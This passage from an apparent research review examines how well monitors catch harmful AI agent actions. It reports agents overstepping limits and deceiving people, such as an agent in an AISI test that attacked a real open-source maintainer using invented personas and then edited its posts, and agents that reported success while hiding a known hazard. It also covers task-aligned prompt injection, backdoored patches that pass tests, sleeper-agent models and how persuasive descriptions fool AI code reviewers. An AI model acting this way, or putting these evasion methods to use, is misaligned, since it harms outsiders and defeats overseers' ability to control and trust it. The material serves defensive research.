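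Developers sometimes need a check on wording. Ahmed and colleagues' chatbot blocks any reply whose cosine similarity to its confidential instructions reaches 0.85, since a leak tends to repeat their words. Leaks had the lowest success rate of the attacks they studied, but they counted a leak as successful only if it reached the same 0.85, so their test would probably have missed leaks that paraphrased the instructions. They trust cosine similarity less for detecting changes in the chatbot's behaviour. Drift above 0.40, the same limit as in Frias's guard, sends the reply for review instead of blocking it. Of the 32 attacks that got past all their defences, 7 changed the chatbot's persona while keeping drift under that limit.

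### Drift as one signal among several

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give semantic drift a smaller part. Their system looks for conversations that become harmful gradually, though each message seems acceptable. It measures drift between the user's stated intent at the start and a summary of the current state. It also tracks how much sensitive information the model has disclosed about each person or organisation, and whether the model's refusals are becoming rarer. The simplest version adds the three signals:

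risk = 0.35 × (drift / 2) + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × falling refusals

Mishra and colleagues call drift a "weak but general indicator" and don't let it trigger an intervention on its own. Drift is 1 when the conversation's vector is at right angles to the opening request's, and this adds only 0.175 to a risk score whose default warning level is 0.45.

On 240 test conversations, drift alone had an AUROC of 0.553, but results varied widely by type of attack. Drift was almost perfect at detecting users who split a forbidden request into innocent pieces (0.992) and users who wore down the model's refusals (1.000). For users who collected harmless-looking facts about someone until they added up to a privacy violation, the AUROC was 0.000. Every harmless conversation of that type had drifted further than every harmful one. Mishra and colleagues later added attacks designed to keep drift low,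 such as asking for harmful content within a role already established in the conversation. Drift alone scored 0.653 on those.

The weighted sum scored 0.598, not much better than drift. On the larger set with the added attacks, a search for better weights gave drift a weight of zero. Mishra and colleagues therefore rely on a small neural network that follows the signals from message to message. Its basic version scored 0.993, but only 0.829 after they had the conversation templates paraphrased, so it had partly learned to recognise particular phrases. A version trained to ignore the type of attack scored 0.919 both before and after the paraphrasing. On attacks written by people, it scored 0.929, against 0.616 for drift alone.

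## Why a harmful action can pass a perfect relevance check

Embedding checks fail partly because they measure relevance badly, and a better judge would fix that. Suppose the finance manager has a judge that measures exactly how much each action the invoice agent proposes would contribute to the repair, and blocks only those that would contribute nothing. It always stops the payroll leak from Section 1 and allows the public-holiday lookup. Harmful actions can still pass, because an action's contribution to the repair is weak evidence of what else it does.

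### Four routes past the judge

An agent can do harm while staying on task in four ways:

- It can add an extra payload to useful work, like a backdoor in the same edit as the corrected date format.
- It can corrupt the result, like the export that silently drops invoices.
- It can use a harmful means to reach the assigned end. The agent can't open the folder it needs, so it logs in with a colleague's password that it found in an old email.
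- It can withhold effort, like the agent that keeps back a repair it is able to make.

Task Shield flags an action only if its total contribution is zero. Suppose the date correction contributes 0.9 to the repair and the payload, a backdoor, contributes 0. The edit with the backdoor scores 0.9 + 0 = 0.9, the same as the edit without it. A higher threshold wouldn't help, since it would stop both edits or neither. Allowing negative scores wouldn't help either, because the backdoor doesn't interfere with the export.

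The judge could instead score each part of the edit and flag any part that contributes nothing. This would catch a backdoor on its own lines, but it would also flag a harmless comment or tidied spacing. It would miss a single line that both fixes the bug and weakens the login check.

The other routes don't need a useless part. An export with a few invoices missing is better for the manager than no export, so the edit that produces it gets a positive score. Using the borrowed password may contribute more than any permitted step, particularly if the permitted way is to wait for an administrator. When the agent withholds effort, everything it does can be useful: it reads the log, finds the fault and writes to the manager. The judge scores only actions, so it doesn't score the repair that the agent leaves out.

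### When two histories look the same

These cases follow from a general limit on monitors, which *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) states formally. The paper introduces a system that holds back an agent's actions until it can check them together. A run's history is everything that has happened in it. Let *h* be a history that ends in a harmful action and *g* one that ends in a harmless action. Let V(*h*) be the part of *h* that a monitor sees, and D the rule it applies to that part.

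If V(h) = V(g), then D(V(h)) = D(V(g)).

The rule receives the same input both times, so a deterministic rule must block both actions or pass both. A rule that flags this input at random with probability *p* catches a share *p* of the harmful cases and wrongly flags the same share of the harmless ones, which is no better than guessing. A more capable model given the same input would have the same problem, because nothing in that input distinguishes *h* from *g*.

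In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent diagnosing an outage reads logs that contain an API key, a kind of password for software. It summarises the failures and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each step is easy to justify, since the agent has to read the logs and the team expects to hear from it. But if the summary includes the key, the message exposes it. A monitor that sees only tool names gets the same list whether or not the key is in the message.

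This argument applies even to a perfect relevance judge that can read every log and every line of code. The judge reduces what it reads to one score, and the rule that blocks or passes the action uses only that score. The backdoored edit and the clean edit both score 0.9, so the rule treats them the same.

The argument doesn't establish how often such pairs occur. If most harmful histories look different from harmless ones, a monitor can still be very useful. A relevance check's usefulness therefore depends on how many harmful actions are irrelevant to the task.

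### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an action is harmful once it has passed a check:

P(harmful | pass) = P(pass | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(pass)

As an invented example, suppose agents take 100,000 actions, of which 1% are harmful, and 98% of the harmless actions pass. The other 2% contribute nothing to the task, so the perfect judge rejects them. The table compares a setting where most harmful actions are on task with one where most are off task.

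| | Harm mostly on task | Harm mostly off task |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful actions that pass | 97% | 4% |
| Harmful actions that pass | 970 of 1,000 | 40 of 1,000 |
| Harmless actions that pass | 97,020 of 99,000 | 97,020 of 99,000 |
| Share of passed actions that are harmful | 970/97,990, or 0.99% | 40/97,060, or 0.04% |

Passing the relevance check cuts the risk of harm to about a twenty-fourth of what it was when harm is mostly off task, but barely changes the risk when harm is mostly on task. The judge is equally accurate about relevance in both cases.

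AgentDojo, where Task Shield did well, is closer to the right-hand column. An attacker who expects a relevance check has good reason to move to the left-hand column.

### Injections written to fit the task

Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, tested such attacks on four web-browsing agents, including OpenAI's Operator. The attacker only has to place content, such as a comment, review or advertisement, on a page the agent will visit. The researchers call the technique task-aligned injection because the planted text is written to look like help with the agent's task, rather than an instruction to abandon it.

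Shapira and colleagues used the technique to cause nine kinds of harm, including switching on the user's camera, leaking passwords and local files, and posting in the user's name. The attacks succeeded 80–100% of the time, even against agents with built-in safety mechanisms. The researchers say the technique works especially well on open-ended requests, such as summarising a page. The agent then plans its own steps and easily adds another.

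Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) found in *VPI-Bench* that the more closely an attacker's task was related to the user's, the more likely the agent was to adopt it. Their benchmark has 306 cases on working copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client. In each case, a pop-up, chat message or email carries an instruction the user never gave, such as to delete a file or send private data to someone. On some platforms, agents that only use a browser fell for the attack in up to 100% of cases, and agents that control a whole computer in up to 51%.

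Both studies tested agents from 2025 rather than monitors. A perfect judge would stop many of these attacks, since switching on a camera, for example, doesn't help to summarise a page, whatever the page claims. The studies matter more for the judges developers have, which are usually language models themselves. If a judge reads the same planted text as the agent, the same framing may well mislead it, and it will then let more of the attacker's actions pass.

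### Harm that no single screen shows

An on-task action can also cause harm when nobody intends it and nobody has planted anything. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 600 scenarios in which an agent runs an office errand across a mail program and a website. In one, a colleague wants a spa session booked for Mei Lin. The session's page lists a hot tub at 40 °C, but Mei's client record notes that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Each page is harmless on its own, and neither mentions the conflict.

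Zhou and colleagues require this of every harmful task. With *I* for the instruction and *o₁* to *oₙ* for the screens the agent sees, their condition is:

harm(I) = false, and harm(oᵢ) = false for every i, but harm(I, o₁, …, oₙ) = true

Each task also has a safe version that differs in one fact. In the safe version of Mei's task, the water is 32 °C, so the agent can open the same pages, fill in the same form and confirm the same booking without hurting anyone. The booking answers the colleague's request equally well in both versions, so a perfect relevance judge would give it the same score. The website always offers a safe alternative, so these cases are closest to the third route, a harmful means to an acceptable end.

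In ten configurations of general-purpose models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, agents carried out the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. They completed at least 91.8% of the safe twins, so they weren't simply failing or refusing. When the user's instruction included a sentence stating the hazard, that rate of harmful actions fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%. Zhou and colleagues took these figures from the website's own log of confirmed bookings, so no model judged the outcome.

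The agents had nearly always seen the facts. They opened the decisive page in at least 99.3% of the runs whose route led through it. In 81–87% of its harmful runs, one DeepSeek model noted the conflict in its reasoning, then confirmed the action anyway and reported success without mentioning the conflict.

Models from Anthropic and OpenAI did much better, with harmful rates of 3.6% or less. Three of their five configurations did so partly by leaving a lot of harmless work undone. But GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort completed 83.6% of the safe twins with a harmful rate of 3.6%, so a current model can avoid most of this harm and still be useful. A relevance check would not have made these models more cautious. SEAM's rates don't estimate how often such conflicts come up in ordinary office work, because Zhou and colleagues put one into every harmful task.

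### The Mythos 5 incident

The most serious known case of an agent using harmful means occurred in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data, called the flag, from a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access to download tools and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from hacking.

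According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst of these, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. Such supply-chain attacks reach their victims through software they trust. The agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

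AISI's investigation of the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the agent did all this to complete the task it had been set. When the investigators questioned Mythos 5 about the maintainer, it sometimes described the attack as the only way it had found into the network. It had come across the project by searching for software that matched the theme of the exercise, but the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. A reader's comment on *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, adds that the flags existed only inside the simulated network. The attack was part of the agent's pursuit of the flag, but it probably would not have helped the agent get it.

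A judge that knew all of this would have scored the attack near zero and blocked it, so strictly speaking, the incident doesn't show a perfect relevance check failing. But the block would have depended on luck. If a machine in the simulated network had installed that project, the same attack could have led to the flag and earned a high score, and it would have wronged the maintainer just as much.

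AISI's own set-up contributed to the overstepping. Some runs had the wrong instructions, which made the challenge look impossible without going out of bounds, and the instructions didn't tell the agents to avoid deceiving people. But Mythos 5 also overstepped in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

Järviniemi and colleagues then replayed the incident with simulated tools. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the agent's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was real and uninvolved. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, although it usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. They think the agent was probably trying to finish the task, but they had little information about the model's training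 and treat this as a hypothesis.

More than one model behaves this way. In 100 other simulated challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Six other models did so in 8% of runs or fewer. GPT-6 Astra usually wrote that its tool results were made up, so it may act differently when they are real. The newer Claude models often suspected that they were in an alignment test, which may explain some of their restraint.

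### A judge that sees only the task and the action

A defender of relevance checks might reply that problems arise when a judge reads too much. An isolated judge would see only the user's task and the proposed action, so text planted on a web page would not reach it directly and the agent could not persuade it.

There are good reasons to isolate a monitor, and Anthropic's coding monitor is already partly isolated. Järviniemi and colleagues point to a separate incident in Anthropic's own testing, in which Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated. The company's monitor, which reviews runs afterwards, would probably not have flagged the incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A judge that never read the reasoning would have been harder to mislead in this way.

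The isolation is incomplete because the proposed action may itself contain an attacker's words, as when an email drafted by the agent quotes a hostile page. The larger problem is that the isolated judge has no information about where a value came from, what the agent found in earlier steps, who will receive a message or what state the system is in. Each omission makes more pairs of different histories indistinguishable to the judge.

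In AISI's test, an isolated judge would have seen an instruction to capture a flag and a proposal to submit a code change to a project. Attacking that project could have been legitimate if it was part of the simulated network, but the proposal would have had the same wording if the project belonged to someone outside the exercise.

Zhou and colleagues measured a loss of this kind while checking their benchmark. They showed a DeepSeek model either all the pages from a task or only one, and asked whether it was safe to proceed. When the model saw all the pages, its answers separated the harmful tasks from their safe twins by 0.88 to 0.92, on a scale where 0 means no separation. When it saw only the page about the person or only the page about the item, the separation averaged 0.00.

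Missing context also causes false alarms. The public-holiday lookup makes sense only if the judge's input includes the fact that the export fails on holidays, which the agent found in the logs. A developer could withhold the persuasive text from the judge and give it selected facts from sources that neither the agent nor an attacker controls, such as a list of the machines in an exercise. That seems better than full isolation, but someone has to decide beforehand which facts will matter.

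### Building harm into relevance

One could also object that this perfect judge uses too narrow an idea of relevance. The finance manager wants an export without a backdoor and wouldn't regard a backdoored one as help. On this view, a harmful action never serves the task, and a judge that passes one has misunderstood what the user asked for. Ning and colleagues' definition of an aligned action already partly reflects this view, because it includes a condition on consequences.

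This definition is reasonable and probably closer to what people mean when they ask for help. But an action now passes only if it contributes to the task and does no harm, and the judge needs different information to check for harm. In Mei's case, it has to know that the booking is for her and compare the water temperature with the limit in her client record. The user's instruction contains none of this information.

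The judgement isn't hard for someone who has the facts. Two people who reviewed a sample of SEAM's tasks declined to carry out the harmful version in all 144 of their judgements, and would have completed the safe twin in 71 of 72. The difficulty for a monitor is getting those facts before it decides, and a broader definition of relevance doesn't provide them.

A broader definition also leaves open whose interests count. Few users want their own accounts compromised, so a judge can fairly assume that their tasks exclude it. It is harder to assume the same about harm to other people, because a user may not know or care about it. AISI's instructions didn't mention outsiders like the maintainer, so a judge would have needed its own rule for how to treat them.

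The judge also has to find out different things for different kinds of harm. To find the backdoor in the invoice code, it must read the changed lines and work out what they allow. To detect missing invoices, it needs an independent count of how many there should be. To flag the borrowed password, it needs information about whose password it is and who may use it. To detect withheld effort, it needs evidence of what the agent could have done, which may not be in a record of what the agent did.

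## Backdoored code that fixes the bug, and what reading the diff catches

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owners would not allow, and a backdoor is a vulnerability that somebody added on purpose. An agent that repairs code produces a patch, which is a set of changes to the program's files. Reviewers usually read a patch as a diff, which shows the exact lines it adds, removes or alters. A backdoored patch can get the same relevance score as a clean one, but their diffs are different, so a reviewer who reads the diff has the evidence but may still misjudge it.

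### What the tests run and what the diff shows

Suppose the invoice export fails because the accounting system now expects the day before the month. The agent's patch corrects the order. It also changes the web page where staff download finished exports, so that the page skips its permission check whenever a request includes a certain eight-character code. The diff would show these changes:

| Change in the diff | Effect on the program | Part of the repair? |
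|---|---|---|
| Alters the line that writes the date | Dates come out in the right order | Yes |
| Adds a line that reads an optional code from the download request | Outsiders can pass a new value into the program | No |
| Adds a condition that skips the permission check for one value of the code | Anyone who knows the value can download every invoice | No |
| Adds a comment that describes the code as support for archived exports | None | Looks like it |

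The company then runs its tests, which export sample invoices, compare the dates with the expected ones, and confirm that a user without permission can't download the file. Every test passes because none of them includes the eight-character code. More tests of the same kind would hardly help. With 26 letters and 10 digits to choose from, there are 36⁸ possible codes, about 2.8 trillion, so a million random guesses would have about one chance in 2.8 million of including the right one.

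Tests check behaviour that someone asked for or worried about, and a backdoor adds behaviour that nobody tests. Passing the tests is good evidence that the patch repairs the export, but almost no evidence that it does nothing else. The backdoor is visible in the diff, where it takes up two lines.

### How often agents write such patches

*Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how easily an outsider can get an agent to fix a bug with backdoored code. Its benchmark, SWEADV, starts from 150 real bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of repair tasks from open-source Python projects. A language model rewrote each report in five ways, producing 750 reports that still describe the original bug but add a requirement that sounds like routine maintenance.

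An agent that follows the added requirement introduces one of five vulnerabilities. The new code may run an attacker's commands, load stored data unsafely, write files wherever the attacker chooses, tie up the program with pointless work, or protect sensitive values with an easily cracked method. The attacker in this scenario can only read an open-source project's public code and file a report, and can't directly change the code, the tests or the agent's patch.

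Trad and colleagues ran one repair agent on three models. They counted an attack as successful only if the patch passed the project's tests and contained the payload, connected to the repaired code so that it would run. A program checked each diff for it, and a further test triggered the payload in an isolated environment. The last row of the table is the row above it divided by the share of altered reports that were repaired.

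| | GPT-5-Mini | MiniMax-M2.5 | DeepSeek-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reports repaired | 55.3% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| Altered reports repaired | 63.5% | 72.9% | 64.1% |
| Payload present | 81.7% | 75.2% | 76.3% |
| Repaired, with payload present | 52.5% | 54.0% | 48.5% |
| Share of test-passing patches with the payload | 82.7% | 74.1% | 75.7% |

On average, 51.7% of the altered reports led to a vulnerable patch that passed the tests. Repair rates changed little, though GPT-5-Mini repaired more bugs from the altered reports, perhaps because these included more detail on how to write the code. Patches that passed the tests were about as likely to contain the payload as patches overall. With GPT-5-Mini, the rates were 82.7% and 81.7%.

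Trad and colleagues kept an altered report only after it had produced the payload in a trial agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the 51.7% doesn't estimate how often an attacker's first attempt would work. The three models are also behind today's best. On the 206 reports that had worked on all three, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a test-passing patch with the payload 85.4% of the time. Trad and colleagues suggest that better coding models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more closely. But they tested Opus 4.5 only on the reports that had worked best, so we can't tell from this comparison whether better models are more vulnerable.

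The attack also removes one of the main advantages of a relevance check: an attacker normally can't change the user's request. Almost anyone can file a bug report in an open-source project, so the attacker can write part of the request. A monitor that compared the patch with the altered report would pass the patch, because the payload is part of what was requested.

### What a reviewer looks for

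A reviewer can start by checking the added lines for new inputs, which are values from outside the program, such as a field in a web request or a server setting. The reviewer can then look for dangerous operations, such as running a command, writing a file or granting access, and trace whether a new input can reach one. In the invoice patch, the code from the download request reaches the permission check. Removed lines need the same attention, because deleting a check can create a backdoor without adding any code.

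The reviewer also compares the changes with the scope of the request. Correcting a date, for example, doesn't require changing the download page. On its own, this is a relevance check on each part of the patch, with the weaknesses described in Section 4. It is more useful for deciding which lines to read more carefully.

Static analysis automates some of this by examining code without running it, usually by matching it against rules for known dangerous patterns. Trad and colleagues found that one such tool, Semgrep, flagged 31.6% to 39.6% of the vulnerable patches that passed the tests, depending on the model that wrote them. Another, Bandit, flagged 10.4% to 13.2%. Semgrep did best when the danger lay in a recognisable operation, such as running a command. It did worse on file paths and on code that ties up the program, where an operation's safety depends on the values it receives.

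A language model that reads the patch can consider such context. In SWEADV, the model judges received the patch and the static-analysis findings, including Semgrep's. They were much better than the tools on file paths and code that ties up a program, but still less reliable than Semgrep on commands and unsafe loading.

### What the accuracy figures mean

The table shows each approach's average accuracy, which is the share of all cases, harmful and harmless, that it labelled correctly. The last two columns are estimates from the published scores.

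| What the detector read | Accuracy | Accuracy if it flagged everything | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bug report (model judge) | 62.3% | about 83% | about 55% |
| The patch (static analysis) | 39.4% | about 78% | about 25% |
| The patch and static-analysis findings (model judge) | 55.4% | about 78% | about 46% |
| All three (model judge) | 65.9% | about 78% | about 59% |
| All three (best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 75.8% | about 78% | about 72% |

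Accuracy depends heavily on the mix of harmful and harmless cases. Trad and colleagues don't state the mix, but their scores fit a screening test with 750 altered reports and 150 original ones, which would make 83% of the cases harmful. Between 75% and 82% of the patches contained the payload, so a detector that flagged every patch would have scored about 78%, slightly more than the best judge, but would have blocked every repair.

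The judges did better on patches than Trad and colleagues suggest when they call the 55.4% result slightly better than a 50–50 chance. By the same estimate, the judges flagged about 46% of the patches with the payload and about 13% of those without it, whereas a coin toss would flag both groups equally often. The judges were using real information in the diff, but they still missed more than half of the backdoors.

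Those false alarms were all on patches that the agent wrote in response to altered reports but without the payload, so they may not indicate how often the judges would flag honest work. When the judges screened reports instead, they wrongly flagged only about 2% of the originals. They had a list of warning signs, such as made-up functions and weakened checks. Without it, their average accuracy on reports fell from 62.3% to 44.5%.

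The judges did best when they read all the evidence together, but their mistakes still look a lot like those of a relevance check. Trad and colleagues sampled 600 backdoors that the judges had missed despite having all the evidence, and used another model to sort the judges' explanations. In 359 cases, the judge had treated the payload as part of an ordinary repair or feature. In another 161, it had required an explicit statement of malicious intent, which a competent attacker is unlikely to supply. One patch added a plausible option to skip some checks, as requested in the report, but also contained code that recorded fingerprints of secret settings. The judge accepted the requested option as a reason for the whole patch.

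These judges were shown the decisive difference and explained it away, unlike the monitors in Section 4 whose input omitted it.

### How a description can change the verdict

Whoever submits the code can also supply an explanation. Contributors to hosted software projects propose changes through pull requests, which contain the diff, a title and a description. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the description influences a reviewing agent when the code stays the same.

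Melo and colleagues took 150 historical fixes for publicly known vulnerabilities and reversed them, so that each diff restored the vulnerability. They then wrote 15 kinds of description for each diff, which included presenting the change as tidying, citing tests, appealing to an expert, and saying that customers were suffering. To concentrate on difficult cases, they kept only the 1,062 pull requests that at least one of two cheap reviewing agents had approved. They gave these to eight reviewing agents, which could search the project's code but were not told to look for security problems.

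Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected roughly 70% or more of the pull requests under every kind of description. The other five agents rejected fewer than 40% under the most effective descriptions, which claimed that someone had already approved the change, that other software required it, or that it fixed a bug. Descriptions were less effective when the reviewer could check them against the diff. When a description mentioned new security tests and the diff contained none, even the small model GPT-5.4-nano often detected the mismatch.

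GLM-5 was most vulnerable to descriptions claiming that a change had already been approved. Of the changes it accepted with such a claim, it rejected over 80% when the same code came with other descriptions. For example, it rejected one diff for "removing critical security features under false pretenses" but accepted the same diff when the description called it an approved clean-up.

A reviewer can reject a pull request without finding the vulnerability. For one class of memory error, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a security reason in only 30% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 20%, often because they described the programming mistake without saying how an attacker could use it. Melo and colleagues also report no results for harmless pull requests, so an agent that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

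In the first experiment of *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) showed six models 247 vulnerable files and 250 repaired ones, with different statements about whether the code was safe. GPT-4o-mini could not tell the two groups apart, whether the wording was neutral or reassuring. Under neutral wording, it flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files and 96.8% of the repaired ones. When told firmly that the code was free of the vulnerability in question, it flagged 3.6% and 2.0%. The drop from 97.2% to 3.6% is therefore not evidence that reassurance reduced its ability to find vulnerabilities.

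Claude Opus 4.5 was steadier. Reassurance lowered its rate on vulnerable files from 95.7% to 88.8%, and on repaired files from 88.0% to 71.2%, so it separated the groups better than before. Reassurance seems to have acted mostly on how readily the models raised an alarm. (Some of the alarms on repaired files were correct, since the files contained other bugs.)

### Reviewing the diff without its description

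In a second experiment, Alexopoulos and colleagues attacked two review tools that real projects use, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, by reintroducing 33 known vulnerabilities from 20 projects. When the description only named the changed files, Claude Code rejected 16 of its 17 cases and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of its 16. Stock phrases claiming expertise or correctness didn't help the attacker, and sometimes made the reviewer more suspicious.

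An attacker who kept revising the description did far better. A language model wrote a detailed case for each change, submitted it to a private copy of the reviewing tool, and revised the text after every rejection, so the real project would see only the final version. Within ten revisions, it won approval in all 17 Claude Code cases and 15 of the 16 CodeRabbit cases, for less than $2 a round. When Alexopoulos and colleagues repeated the reviews, Claude Code approved again 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%. The one failure involved a function notorious for running whatever text it receives, which CodeRabbit flagged every time, whatever the description claimed.

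They then removed the descriptions from the 32 successful pull requests and reran the reviews, which restored detection in 16. Removing the commit messages (short notes attached to each saved change) and code comments restored it in 12 more. The remaining four had also passed with the bare list of file names, so persuasion doesn't explain why they passed.

That is a strong argument for letting a reviewer judge the diff before seeing the author's account of it. Comments also have to be removed, because they are part of the diff and can repeat that account. In one attack on CodeRabbit, the tool searched the code for a safety measure and found its name in a comment the attacker had planted, but the measure was missing from the code that ran.

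Hiding the description has drawbacks. A reviewer can't judge the scope of a change without knowing its purpose, and in SWEADV the judges did better when they read the bug report as well as the patch. The two results are compatible because the altered report in SWEADV contained the attacker's request, which was itself evidence. Alexopoulos and colleagues don't report how the tools treated benign pull requests without descriptions. If hiding the text simply makes reviewers more suspicious, it will produce more false alarms.

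A sensible compromise is to review twice. The reviewer first works out from the diff alone what the new code allows, then reads the description and checks each claim. Melo and colleagues recommend the second step, testing claims against the diff, the surrounding code or independent evidence. For the invoice patch, the reviewer would learn from the first reading that a certain code bypasses the permission check. They might then read in the description that this is support for archived exports, but they would already know what the change does.

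### Vulnerabilities that agents copy

Agents also write vulnerable code when nobody is trying to trick them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents pick up flaws from the code around them. They removed a section of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write it again from a description of what it should do. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project contained a safety check and one where it didn't.

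All five agents wrote secure code less often in the version without the check. On average, the share of working implementations that resisted a known attack was 35.4 percentage points lower, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 91% to 42%. In another set of 96 tasks, the agent built a new web application alongside existing ones that it didn't need to use. Compared with having no existing applications, vulnerable ones lowered the share of new applications that were correct and secure by only 3.4 points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. The effect is much larger when the agent has to study the surrounding code to do its job.

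The agents could often recognise flaws in code they had just written. When Sun and colleagues asked three of them to review their vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked to explain their choices, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere. Few agents warned about the flaw without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the possible flaw in 11.8% of its final messages about vulnerable code, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

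Telling agents to follow the project's style made the copying worse, while a general reminder about security reduced it but didn't stop it. Asking for a review afterwards looks more promising, since it takes little effort and often finds the flaw. But Sun and colleagues asked only about code they knew was vulnerable, so their results don't show how often an agent would report a flaw in sound code.

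This kind of flaw is hard to spot by reading the diff. The new lines have a clear purpose and resemble the rest of the project, which reviewers normally take as a good sign. The flaw may also be a missing check, which leaves no suspicious line in the diff. The reviewer then has to know which check belongs there, and the neighbouring code won't help if it lacks the check too.

### Agents with a tampered model

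An attacker can also put a backdoor in the agent's model, meaning a hidden response in the model rather than a hidden way into the program the model writes. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes such a model as having learned to carry out an attacker's instruction whenever a trigger phrase appears. The model behaves normally almost all the rest of the time, which makes the tampering hard to detect. In earlier work by Anthropic, several kinds of safety training failed to remove such behaviour.

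The tampering can happen when a developer adapts an existing model to a new job. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make a coding agent run an attacker's code. A company could introduce the problem just by training on someone else's data or starting from someone else's model.

An attacker may not need to train a model to backdoor it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent model into a "sleeper agent" by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small units that make up the network. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that the edited agent runs the attacker's command when it meets a specific trigger. Microsoft has not seen the technique in real attacks,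 according to Kobie's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (2026). The company also found that leading AI agents could identify the unusual edits by examining the model.

If a tampered agent puts a backdoor in its patch, a reviewer can find it like any other backdoor, because the diff contains the same lines whatever the agent's reasons for writing them. But the diff may not show commands that the agent ran while working. And if the reviewer is also an agent using the same tampered model, the attacker might be able to trigger an approval. Companies can detect edits made after a model's publication by comparing their downloaded copy with the publisher's original file, but this would not reveal poisoning that happened before publication.

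### Whether agents should replace human reviewers

In *The End of Code Review*, a position paper without new experiments, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents can now do everything code review is for, faster and at lower cost. Agents write more code than people can read, and people facing a long queue of plausible patches tend to approve them because the tests pass. Earlier research at Microsoft concluded that human reviews seldom find deep logical bugs. An agent can read the whole file, its history and its tests for every change, and it doesn't get tired. Monperrus concludes that requiring a person to read everything creates a bottleneck and a false sense of safety.

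Monperrus also lists reasons for caution. An agent may silently approve a change where a person would admit to being unsure. If the same family of models writes and reviews the code, it may have the same blind spots in both roles. Text hidden in a patch can manipulate the reviewing agent, and no known defence fully prevents this. Proposed remedies include several independent reviewers based on different models, and models specialised in security. Using several reviewers would also make rehearsal harder, because an attacker would have to satisfy all of them.

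None of these studies gave people and agents the same backdoored diffs, so they can't show whether people or agents are better at finding backdoors. Alexopoulos and colleagues expect that human reviewers would be suspicious of their elaborate pull requests, but didn't test this. The maintainer in the Mythos 5 incident refused the malicious code, which is one case in people's favour. The testers in Section 1 who approved most of the dangerous commands are evidence against people, although they were answering permission requests rather than reviewing code.

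Monperrus would reserve human review for unusual and high-risk changes, and trigger it when an agent reports uncertainty or a change crosses a set threshold. SWEADV suggests relying on the threshold. Of the 600 missed backdoors that Trad and colleagues sampled, only 5 were missed because of ambiguity. In most of the others, the judge had a definite but mistaken explanation for the payload, so it probably would not have reported uncertainty. A threshold based on the diff doesn't depend on the judge's confidence. The company in the invoice example could let an agent approve a change to the date format, but require a person to read any patch that touches a permission check.

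## Private data sent out in the arguments of a legitimate tool call

A backdoor stays in the code, where a reviewer can find it in the diff. An email or web search may change no files, so the evidence is in the call's arguments, and once the call is sent, someone else has the data. In the example from Section 1, the invoice agent emails the accounting software's supplier for help and includes customers' bank details. The agent has chosen the right tool for a sensible step, but the email would be just as useful for the repair without the bank details.

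### Permission to read and permission to send

The finance manager gave the agent access to customer records so that it could trace the fault. This permission covers reading a customer's bank details, but whether the agent may also send them depends on the recipient and the purpose.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ToolPrivacyBench*, represent such permissions as a matrix with a row for each private fact and a column for each tool. An entry is 1 if the tool needs the fact for its purpose and 0 if it doesn't. An invented matrix for the invoice repair might look like this:

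| Private fact | Accounting system | Email to the supplier | Report to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's bank details | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Customer's name | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Company's software licence number | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Labelling facts as sensitive would not be enough to produce this matrix. Bank details are the most sensitive item in it, but the accounting system needs them to collect payments.

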